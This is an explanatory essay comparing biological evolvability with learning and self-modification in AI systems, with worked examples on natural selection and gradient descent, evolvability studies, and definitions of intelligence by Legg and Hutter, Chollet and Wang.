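# Evolvability and Intelligence: Whether They Are Separable, and Whether Machine Learning or Self-Modification Can Outpace Biological Evolution

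## How selection, learning and redesign change a system

Evolvability is the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that natural selection can turn into adaptation. Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Can a system have one without the other? And can a machine that learns by training, or one that rewrites its own workings, improve faster than living things do by natural selection?

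HIV has no nervous system, but it evolves very quickly. In *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, Perelson and Ribeiro (2013) estimate that the virus infects about 100 million cells a day in one chronically ill patient. Each infection requires a new copy of a genome almost 10,000 letters long, and about one copy in five has a substituted letter. That makes about 20 million altered copies a day. Only about 30,000 single-letter substitutions are possible, so every one of them occurs daily, along with many of the possible pairs. If a single substitution is enough to defeat a drug, the resistant variant probably exists in the patient before treatment starts.

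The newsletter Latent Space reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Models of this kind normally run with frozen weights, meaning that the numbers set in training do not change while the model is in use, so solving the problems does not change the model. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this practice to the cost and complexity of constant updating.

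The contrast between a virus and a model does not settle whether evolvability and intelligence are separable. A single virus particle does not evolve any more than a single model does. The population of viruses evolves, and the model has been trained and will probably have a successor. The answer depends largely on what changes and whether it changes through natural selection, learning or redesign.

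### Natural selection

Darwin presented natural selection as a struggle for existence. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to its logic. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, asked for only three things:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring correlate in fitness (heredity).

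While these conditions hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the third condition, heritable fitness, is slightly stronger than necessary. Offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait, and Lewontin later worded the condition that way. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then.

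Fitness here means the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves. An organism with an even chance of having ten offspring or none has a fitness of five, regardless of how many it ends up having.

A small example shows the conditions at work. A population contains 100 bacteria of type A and 900 of type B. In each generation an A leaves three descendants on average and a B leaves two, all exact copies of the parent. If *p* is the share of A, and W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> are the two fitnesses, the share in the next generation is

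p′ = pW<sub>A</sub> / (pW<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>B</sub>).

For the first step this gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.8), or about 0.143. Repeating the step gives the following:

| Generation | Type A | Type B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1,800 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 900 | 3,600 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 7,200 | 27.3% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 14,400 | 36.0% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 28,800 | 45.8% |
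| 6 | 72,900 | 57,600 | 55.9% |

The average in this table improved because the proportions of the types shifted, not because any individual bacterium got better. Type B's share fell by half without any fight between the types, and its numbers still grew 64-fold. Lewontin makes the same point about two bacterial strains in a broth with surplus food, where a difference in division time is enough for selection to occur.

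Both types in the table existed at the start, and selection only changed how common each was. New variants come from mutation and, in sexual species, from new combinations of genes. For this reason the botanist Hugo de Vries described selection as a mere sieve, a view that Godfrey-Smith rejects in a later textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. One reason to side with Godfrey-Smith is that selection, by making one mutation common, makes it much more likely that a second will arise that builds on it. Suppose a second mutation helps only bacteria of type A. At the start it could occur in 100 suitable individuals, and six generations later it could occur in 72,900.

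More mutation does not always mean more adaptation. *Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo* (Cuevas, Geller and colleagues, 2015) reports about four mutations per thousand letters of viral DNA in patients' blood cells, the highest rate then reported for any biological entity. The patients' own enzymes caused 98% of these mutations by editing the viral DNA. The mutation frequency was 44 times lower in virus circulating in the blood plasma, because a large fraction of the mutated genomes were too damaged to reach it.

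Lewontin's conditions are relevant to machines partly because they don't require an organism or any particular mechanism of inheritance, so culture would do as well as genes. Test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, which Lewontin describes, are an especially clear example of evolution in something with no intelligence. Strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme, and occasional copying errors produced new strands. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, and as long as the raw materials lasted, one mutant strand would leave about 40,000 times as many copies as one original strand within an hour.

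Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues that selection can act on variation that already leans towards useful changes, although selection then explains less of the result. He sees no theoretically important distinction between natural and artificial selection. He also shows that a difference in the speed of reproduction can be enough to make one type more common than another. Suppose individuals of two types reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Each individual has two offspring, but after ten days one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32. Any comparison of speeds therefore has to count descendants per unit of time, not only per parent.

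Variation, heredity and differences in fitness do not guarantee improvement. Godfrey-Smith's chapter describes a population in which tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but those offspring tend to be slightly shorter than their parents. The two tendencies can cancel exactly, leaving the population unchanged. All three conditions are still met, because heredity in this population is imperfect but real.

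### Learning by gradient descent

Learning changes one individual, or one model, through its experience. Nothing has to reproduce or die.

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units in layers. Training changes the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training that come before people use a model. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it on narrower material and with rewards for good answers.

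Gradient descent does most of the adjusting, repeatedly shifting all the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the rule, which in words is new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope. The slope is how steeply the error rises as the weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

One step worked by hand shows this. The example model has a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², so the best value of *w* is 3. It starts at *w* = 0, where the error is 9, with a learning rate of 0.1.

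- The slope of the error is 2(w − 3), which at w = 0 is −6.
- The new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6.
- The error is now (0.6 − 3)² = 5.76.

The next step takes *w* to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after ten steps *w* is about 2.68. A real model has billions of weights, and its error depends on them in a far more complicated way, but the same rule applies, with a separate slope for each weight.

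Too high a learning rate overshoots the minimum and too low a rate makes progress slow, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains. In the example, a rate of 1 sends *w* from 0 to 6 and back forever, while a rate of 1.1 moves it further from the minimum at 3 with every step.

Freezing the weights stops this process, but not necessarily all learning. A model can improve within a session from what it reads, and software around the model can keep notes between sessions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such notes on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The control agent could search about 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. Another agent, using the same frozen model, wrote itself a short rule after every attempt. When told only whether it had succeeded,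 it succeeded 1.6 times as often as the control. When also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as the control and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved.

These gains are real but narrower than they may look. The agent repeated the same tasks, sometimes after reading the solution, so the experiment mainly measures whether it kept and reused its experience. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory software. Two different models each did better with the other's notes than with none. This result is more interesting for a comparison with evolution, because it shows that a written rule, unlike a weight change, can pass from one model to another at once.

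### Redesign

Redesign means editing part of a system based on some idea of what that part does. An engineer can do this from outside. Self-modification is redesign in which the system edits its own code, weights or learning procedure.

The one-weight model shows how redesign differs from learning. Gradient descent changed *w* but left the learning rate at 0.1. If the program could also inspect its error formula and calculate that the slope changes by 2 for every unit of *w*, it could set the rate to 0.5. The next step would then be 0 − 0.5 × (−6) = 3, which reaches the target at once, whereas ten steps at the old rate fell short. If it set the rate to 1.1 instead, each step would move *w* further from 3. A change to the learning procedure affects all later learning, for better or worse, which is why people both expect so much from self-modification and fear it.

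If a machine's rules describe completely how it will react to anything, how can the rules change? Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, with only temporary validity, and compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. Fixed rules determine how the changeable rules may change. In gradient descent, for example, the instruction "subtract rate times slope" can stay fixed while the rate varies, or a deeper instruction can stay fixed while that one varies too.

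Current models can already make some edits of this sort, at least to other models. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) discusses a paper in which GPT-6 Astra significantly improved a small language model's mathematics by editing its weights directly, with no training run. The small model fell into loops once its output grew long enough, so it failed any problem that needed a longer answer. Goedecke argues that Astra repaired a specific defect and that a good human researcher could have done the same. That seems a fair objection to the word "superhuman", but the edit is still redesign, because Astra found a fault and fixed it rather than trying changes blindly.

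In a forum thread titled *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Charlie Steiner remarked that future systems might redesign their own architecture in a way that resembles deliberate engineering. He said neither evolution nor human learning is a great analogy for this.

### Generations, training runs and single edits

Selection acts over generations, so how long it takes depends on how quickly the organism reproduces. In the table above, type A had a 50% advantage and needed six generations to pass half the population. With a 1% advantage, it would need about 221. HIV has a generation time of slightly less than two days, according to *Recombination Rate and Selection Strength in HIV Intra-patient Evolution*, so 221 generations take a little over a year. For humans, at 25 years a generation, they take about 5,500 years. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes would complete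 them within a day.

Learning happens within a lifetime or, for a model, within a training run of weeks or months made up of many small steps. Redesign happens through single edits. Changing a learning rate takes seconds, but finding the right value may take years of research, and checking that the edit helped may take another training run. Selection, learning and redesign should therefore be compared by how much a step improves the system, and at what task, rather than by how long the step lasts. An RNA strand copies itself in minutes while a training run takes months, but this doesn't make RNA likely to overtake language models in mathematics.

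### Turing's comparison with evolution

The question of speed also comes from Turing's 1950 paper. Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation, and estimated that sixty people writing its program by hand might finish in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it.

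Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages".

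According to this argument, an experimenter has two advantages over natural selection. First, an experimenter can measure improvements faster. A 1% advantage takes hundreds of generations to show in the composition of a population, while a person who can examine two machines side by side may see which is better the same day. Second, an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

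Turing hoped for this but did not demonstrate it, and other remarks in the same paper cast doubt on the second advantage. A teacher, Turing wrote, will often know very little about what happens inside the machine, and this ignorance would make causes hard to trace. Turing also recommended including a random element in learning machines, arguing that random search tends to beat systematic search when many solutions would do. The case for quicker measurement is stronger. Turing observed that the number of rewards and punishments limits how much a pupil can learn from them, so the pupil also needs a richer channel. The bank experiment of Tablan and colleagues supports this, since corrections taught the agent much more than verdicts alone did. Natural selection has no such channel, because everything that happens in an organism's life affects selection only through its number of descendants.

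Both advantages, however, come from the intelligence the experimenter already has. If Godfrey-Smith is right that selection can act on directed variation and that a breeder's choice counts as selection, then Turing's procedure is still selection, with better-aimed mutations and faster judging, provided that each new machine inherits most of its design from the better of the earlier ones. Turing was comparing it with selection as it mostly happens in nature, where mutations arise without regard to what would help and variants are tested only by how many descendants they leave.

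## What the ability to evolve is

Natural mutations are undirected, so a population's evolvability depends on how often they happen to be useful. Useful mutations arise regularly in some populations and almost never in others. Biologists disagree, however, about what the term "evolvability" covers.

Evolvability is a disposition, like solubility. A population can be evolvable even when it isn't changing, just as sugar in a dry jar is soluble even when it isn't dissolving. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, use the same comparison to distinguish variation (the differences individuals actually show) from variability (their propensity to vary).

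The disposition belongs to populations and lineages, because selection changes the mix of individuals, not the individuals themselves. Brown's *What evolvability really is* also describes evolvability as a dispositional property of populations. Wagner and Altenberg use the term more loosely when they speak of the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. That works as shorthand, because a genome influences how usefully its bearer's descendants will vary, but the variants and the selection among them still require descendants.

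Draghi and Wagner (2008) argue that evolvability can improve without competition between whole populations. Some critics had inferred otherwise, but Draghi and Wagner reply that a model from 1981 had already refuted them. Wagner and Altenberg explain that a gene variant that makes useful mutations more frequent elsewhere in the genome will often share a genome with a mutation it helped to produce, and will spread along with it. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and breaks up such pairs, so this explanation works well for bacteria but poorly for animals.

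### Standing variation, useful mutations and innovation

The geneticist David Houle measured evolvability by the heritable variation that a population already contains, relative to the average of the trait:

CV<sub>A</sub> = 100 × √V<sub>A</sub> / mean,

where V<sub>A</sub> is the part of the trait's variance that responds to selection. The older measure, heritability, divides V<sub>A</sub> by the total variance instead. The two can rank traits in opposite orders. Suppose the insects in a population are 100 mm long on average, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and lay 10 eggs on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Half the variance in length responds to selection, but only a tenth of the variance in eggs. Heritability is then 0.5 for length and 0.1 for eggs, while CV<sub>A</sub> is 2.8% for length and 15.8% for eggs. Real populations typically show this pattern, according to *Understanding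 and using quantitative genetic variation*: fertility has low heritability and high evolvability, and body size the reverse.

Wagner and Altenberg's definition concerns the variants that mutation could produce, whether or not any organism carries them yet. These depend on the genotype-phenotype map, the relation between an organism's genes and its body and behaviour. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* contrasts this definition with one that the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart published in 1998, which counts any heritable variation in the phenotype, regardless of fitness. Under the 1998 definition, organisms with damaging mutations would add to evolvability as much as improved ones, which seems wrong. Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, adds that the variation must not be lethal and should tend to be functional even in circumstances the organism has never met.

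Other biologists reserve the word "evolvability" for long-run innovation, such as the origin of multicellular bodies. A population may have faster and slower versions of an enzyme but no available mutation that would let the enzyme catalyse a different reaction. The population can then improve the enzyme's existing function but not acquire the new one.

The same bacterial colony can be evolvable by one of these definitions and not by another. A colony that has just grown from one cell contains almost no genetic differences, so its evolvability on Houle's measure is close to zero. It may still produce a mutant that resists an antibiotic within days, which would make it quite evolvable in Wagner and Altenberg's sense. Neither fact is enough to predict whether its remote descendants will evolve a new kind of body. The capacity for useful mutations is the most helpful definition for comparing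 evolvability with intelligence, because standing variation runs out unless something replenishes it, and nobody can measure long-run innovation in advance.

### Why evolvability is not automatic

In the late 1950s the computer scientist Richard Friedberg tried to evolve working computer programs by mutating their code and selecting the better ones. Wagner and Altenberg report that the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did, so no adaptation occurred. A single wrong letter usually stops a program from working at all, rather than making it slightly worse. Friedberg had variation, heredity and selection, but nearly all the programs one mutation away from a fairly good one were useless.

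John Koza succeeded in 1992 by representing programs differently, as trees of expressions, and exchanging whole branches between them. In the formula (a + b) × c, for example, (a − d) can replace the branch (a + b), and the result is still a valid formula that may do part of the task. Wagner and Altenberg conclude that selection can solve a problem only if the problem's coding lets random changes sometimes improve a solution.

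Organisms face the same difficulty, since a gene may affect many parts of the body at once. Suppose a mutation has a 10% chance of improving one function and a 50% chance of harming each of nine others. The probability of an improvement without any harm is 0.1 × 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or about 1 in 5,000. If the mutation affected only the one function, the probability would be 1 in 10. Wagner and Altenberg therefore expect modularity, the separate genetic control of separate functions, to raise evolvability. They cite an experiment in which researchers switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in the wings, legs and antennae of fruit flies. Complete eyes grew there and responded to light.

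Development can also adjust the rest of the body to a change. Without such adjustment, a mutation that enlarged a finch's upper beak might leave the beak unable to close. Kirschner describes experiments by Cliff Tabin in which adding a single signalling protein, BMP4, gave birds bigger beaks that worked, because the head changed shape as well. Kirschner says that random changes to a mechanical device, by contrast, either do nothing or break it.

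### A gene network that selection prepares for new targets

It is harder to explain how such a helpful map could arise, because selection acts on present differences and cannot favour a genome for its future benefits. Draghi and Wagner see this as an empirical question about how well past environments predict future ones, not as a paradox. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) applied that idea in a simulation in *How evolution learns to generalise*.

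Their organism resembles an insect with four body parts, such as antennae and front wings. Four traits describe each part, making 16 in all, and each trait tends towards +1 or −1. Only two settings of each part are ever useful, roughly "present" and "absent". Leaving aside mirror images, these settings combine into a family of eight well-formed bodies. The simulation runs as follows:

1. The genotype specifies how active each gene is at the start, and how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of the others.
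2. During development the genes act on one another until an adult pattern results.
3. The program compares the adult with a target body. If every trait is fully +1 or −1, the benefit is simply the share of traits that match, so 12 matches out of 16 give 0.75.
4. Random mutations shift the starting activities and, more rarely and much more slightly, the connections between genes. The program keeps a mutation only if it raises fitness for the current target.
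5. After a fixed number of generations the target changes. Only three of the eight bodies ever serve as targets.

If two traits are both +1 in the target, a connection through which one gene raises the other brings the adult closer to the target, so selection tends to keep that connection. Over many generations, connections build up between traits that selection has favoured together. Richard Watson, one of the co-authors, had shown in earlier work that this process is mathematically equivalent to the way a simple neural network stores associations.

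The researchers tested what the network had acquired by holding its connections fixed, setting the starting activities at random and recording which bodies developed. The result depended on how often the target had changed and on whether connections carried a fitness penalty.

| Conditions during evolution | Bodies that the network came to produce |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise body, matching none of the three targets |
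| New target every 40,000 generations | The three targets, and more rarely three others from the family |
| New target every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| New target every 20,000 generations, with a cost on connections that favours having few | All eight bodies in the family |

The penalty on connections mattered because some traits occur together in the three targets only by chance. If front wings and antennae do, a network with unpenalised connections will link them and have difficulty producing bodies with only one of the two. Traits within a single part go together in every target, so the connections between them help enough to outweigh the penalty, while most other connections do not. With no penalty and a new target every 20,000 generations, the network at first became better at producing both past and unseen bodies. Later it kept improving on past bodies but got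 worse on unseen ones, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Random noise in the targets delayed overfitting, and a penalty that favoured weak connections prevented further decline on unseen bodies, but neither enabled the network to produce the whole family. When the penalty was too high, the network learned nothing.

In a final test, the connections stayed fixed while the starting activities evolved towards each of the eight target bodies. The sparsely connected network adapted fastest. The networks from the other conditions failed to reach one of the eight, even after 2,500 generations.

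This simulation shows that selection for immediate benefit alone can make later mutations more useful. However, the researchers built its world from interchangeable parts, and every future body in it recombines pieces of past ones. Its forerunner, *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008), has the same limitation. In that study, simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules adapted rapidly to new goals after evolving under goals that combined the same subgoals differently.

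Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, simulated the evolution of a network of 100 genes on a fitness landscape with many local peaks, where a population easily gets stuck because every small change reduces fitness. When each gene set one trait, evolution failed to find the best solution in 1,000 attempts. With a network that had evolved over many earlier episodes, it succeeded from all 1,000 random starting points. The organisms started out about equally fit in both cases, so the evolved network had made them better at evolving without making them better adapted. A single solution could satisfy every constraint in this landscape, which was also the one where the network had evolved. The result is therefore evidence that the network helped evolution find new solutions, but not that it would help organisms cope with a new environment.

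### Evolvability as generalisation

Kounios and colleagues write that "evolvability is to evolution as generalization is to learning". A learner generalises when it picks up a regularity that also holds in new cases, rather than only memorising the answers it has seen. Similarly, a lineage is evolvable when its genotype-phenotype map favours new forms of the same general kind as those that succeeded before, rather than only reproducing the old ones. Past environments correspond to training data, and new environments to test data.

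The parallel is useful but doesn't cover everything that makes a population evolvable. A larger population produces more mutants, and a higher mutation rate can help up to a point, but neither reflects anything about past environments. Kounios and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing more variability from "smarter" variability. It is a separate question whether smarter variability would make evolution itself intelligent.

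*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) extends the parallel to very large systems. Like the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who developed a formal theory of evolvability, Frank treats natural selection as a form of learning. Older statistical theory predicted that a model with too many adjustable numbers would memorise its data. Machine learning researchers have recently found "double descent" instead, in which a model's error on new inputs first falls as the model grows, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. One explanation is that a very large model can fit the data in many ways, and that simple, general solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so learning is more likely to arrive at them.

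Frank applies this to regulatory connections between genes. Organisms with more connections should find more general solutions, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. Within one organism, old regulatory circuits should generalise better than recent ones. The "great leap" is the point at which a lineage begins to accumulate abilities that each cover a whole class of challenges, instead of separate fixes.

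Frank's article presents no new data, and its main prediction fits poorly with the simulation of Kouvaris and colleagues. Their network of 16 genes has 256 possible connections and only 48 trait values to match across the three targets. By that crude count it was much larger than its training data, yet it overfitted until connections were penalised. Frank thinks that biology penalises complexity only weakly. Perhaps far larger networks generalise without a penalty, as large neural networks do, but someone would have to show this for networks that change by mutation and selection. The ability to generalise is also different from the speed of adaptation. HIV has a tiny genome and would presumably rank low on Frank's scale, but it can evolve resistance to a drug very quickly.

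### Robustness, plasticity and learning

Robustness is the ability to keep functioning despite mutations or other disturbances. Total robustness would rule out evolution, because mutations would have no effects for selection to act on. But partial robustness can help evolution, because, as Kirschner points out, when organisms suppress the harmful effects of mutations, the population accumulates more genetic variation, some of which may prove useful when conditions change.

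Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behaviour in different environments, as when a plant grows taller in the shade. This requires no heritable difference. Biologists have not always distinguished plasticity from evolvability. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* lists the ability to show plasticity among the published characterisations of evolvability. Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues (2020), in *On the use of the coefficient of variation*, treat them as separate properties and argue that the same scale is not suitable for both. Dividing a trait's variation by its average allows a meaningful comparison of evolvability between traits, but not of plasticity.

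Plasticity can nevertheless lead to evolution. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to ether, which can cause a second pair of wings to develop, and bred from the flies that responded most. After several generations, flies in this line grew four wings without ether. The ether had revealed existing heritable differences in susceptibility. The line evolved as selection accumulated these differences, although each fly's response to ether was an example of plasticity.

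Learning likewise changes an individual, so it is not evolution. The pups of a mouse that has learned a maze are not born knowing the way. However, mice may inherit a greater or lesser capacity to learn mazes, and selection can act on that capacity, so a population may evolve better learners.

### Mules, last survivors, antibody cells and AI releases

A sterile mule may be well adapted to mountain paths and able to learn a route, but it has no evolvability because it will have no descendants. A thousand sterile mules that differ in stamina have no evolvability either, since none of them can pass the difference on. Breeders can still improve mules by choosing the horses and donkeys whose mule offspring work best. The horses and donkeys are then the populations that evolve, and breeders use the mules' performance only to choose the parents.

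The last member of a species is a more awkward case. Suppose only one male and one female rhinoceros remain, and the male dies. The female's genome has not changed, but the species can no longer evolve, so evolvability depends partly on things outside the organism. Someone who takes Wagner and Altenberg's wording literally could object that her genome still has the ability but lacks the opportunity to use it, just as sugar in a dry jar is still soluble. That objection is reasonable if stored sperm or cloning could continue the line. Otherwise there will never be another population that could have the ability. A last surviving bacterium would be different, because it can found a population alone by dividing.

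The antibody-producing cells in a person's body evolve. When a germ enters, the cells whose antibodies bind to it multiply and mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate. Cells that bind more tightly are more likely to survive and divide again, and their daughter cells inherit the altered genes. This is natural selection in a population of cells. Wagner and Altenberg class antibody binding among the simple traits that genes control directly, which may be one reason random mutations improve it so readily. The person doesn't evolve, and their children won't inherit the improved genes, because these cells don't contribute to eggs or sperm. For the person, the same process amounts to learning, in the sense that an individual's experience has improved its later response.

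Whether a series of AI model releases is an evolving population depends on how the developer makes them. A million identical copies of a model with frozen weights are not an evolving population, because they do not vary. A sequence of versions does not prove that selection took place either, since engineers may have revised a single design twice without any competing variant. Selection occurs when a developer trains several candidates and builds the next version from the best. It also occurs when outsiders modify openly published weights and other people copy and modify the more popular results. The population is the candidates in the first case and the modified models in the second.

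What a new model inherits also varies. If its training starts from the predecessor's weights, it inherits those. If the developer trains it from scratch with much the same code, data and settings, it inherits that recipe but not the weights. If the developer also replaces the recipe and keeps only the name, the new model inherits nothing, and the series is not evolving, however much each version improves on the last. Even where there is heredity, a released model usually cannot produce its own variants, so the lineage depends on people and computers to make them, as the rhinoceros depended on a mate.

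## What intelligence is, and which definitions include adaptation

Whether a model that never changes after its release can be intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects many definitions, from "the capacity to acquire capacity" to whatever intelligence tests measure. It also asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but the child adapts quickly to new situations, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means present ability or the ability to gain new abilities. The disagreement is sharper for frozen models, which can do a great deal even though their weights no longer change.

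### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever supplies them, such as a game or a series of questions. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

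- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
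- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

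IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can do nothing outside chess, which is a fairly complex environment. A program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it gets some reward in almost every environment.

An agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens. However, the rule π can stay fixed, because the history is one of its inputs. For example, an agent guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads might use the rule "guess one, unless most tosses so far gave two heads, in which case guess two". This fixed rule adapts its guesses to biased coins. A model with frozen weights could therefore score highly if it learns well in context. It would have to remember what has happened in the current environment, but it wouldn't have to carry anything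 over to the next, because the formula evaluates each environment from a fresh start.

The formula does not count descendants. Legg and Hutter joke that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so Υ can only be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn it into a practical test. The weights are a more serious difficulty. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also think of general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments, but argue that any way of combining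 them into one number is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter unintentionally support this objection by admitting that humans might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. Because Υ leaves that question open, it departs somewhat from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", though it may still measure something useful.

### Acquiring new skills efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the worry that developers can buy skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level at a task its developers know in advance. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills:

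I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> θ<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

The average runs over a chosen range of tasks T. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value of doing so. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is the probability of that course. The fraction at the end matters most. Its three quantities are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

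- **Priors (P)** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. Lessons that repeat what it has already absorbed add nothing.
- **Generalization difficulty (GD)** is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also passes the final test, GD is zero.

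Suppose two systems take the same course, both with priors of 0.2 and a generalization difficulty of 0.3. One needs ten lessons, which count as 0.4 of experience, and the other needs a hundred, which count as 0.8. Dividing generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the first and 0.3/1.0 = 0.3 for the second. On this measure the faster learner is more intelligent, even though both end up equally skilled.

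Chollet's definition of intelligence requires learning. Chollet distinguishes the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of what the system has learned. A procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. A model with frozen weights can still acquire a skill by working out an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its context, so it is reasonable to treat the model and its changing context together as the intelligent system. Chollet's formalism requires some stored state to change, but does not require that state to consist of weights.

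Chollet's definition does not require memory that lasts from one task to the next. For simplicity, he has the system begin each task with only its priors, though the scheme could be extended to lifelong learning. Evolution matters only as a source of what the system starts with, and a system that got the same starting equipment from an engineer would score the same. Humans seem to be born expecting objects to persist, for example, and such knowledge belongs in the denominator, where it lowers the score. But Chollet treats inherited ways of learning as part of the intelligence he wants to measure.

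*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is nothing more than that. This doubt seems right for the everyday sense of the word. Most people would call a doctor intelligent for diagnosing difficult cases well after thirty years of practice, but on Chollet's measure the thirty years count against the doctor. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

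### Adapting with insufficient knowledge

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system lacks knowledge when it has no ready solution to a problem, and lacks resources when it has too little time or computing power to consider every possibility. Wang observes that most people don't call an ordinary sorting program intelligent. The definition explains this because the program has a complete method and never needs a better one.

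Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes intelligence as "the experience-driven form of adaptation" and notes that people's solutions to the same problem often change over time. Of the four definitions, this one makes change during use most explicit. It also implies some memory, because past experience has to affect later behaviour, but it sets no minimum for how long that memory must last. The words "experience-driven" exclude evolution, because natural selection can adapt a lineage even if none of its members learns.

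Legg and Hutter consider the clause about resources either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the clause is unnecessary. If someone built a machine with practically unlimited power, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent for that reason. A rat with human-level abilities also wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against the clause about resources, but it doesn't apply to the one about knowledge, since Legg and Hutter's own agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people speak of animals and human experts.

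### Matching a human profile

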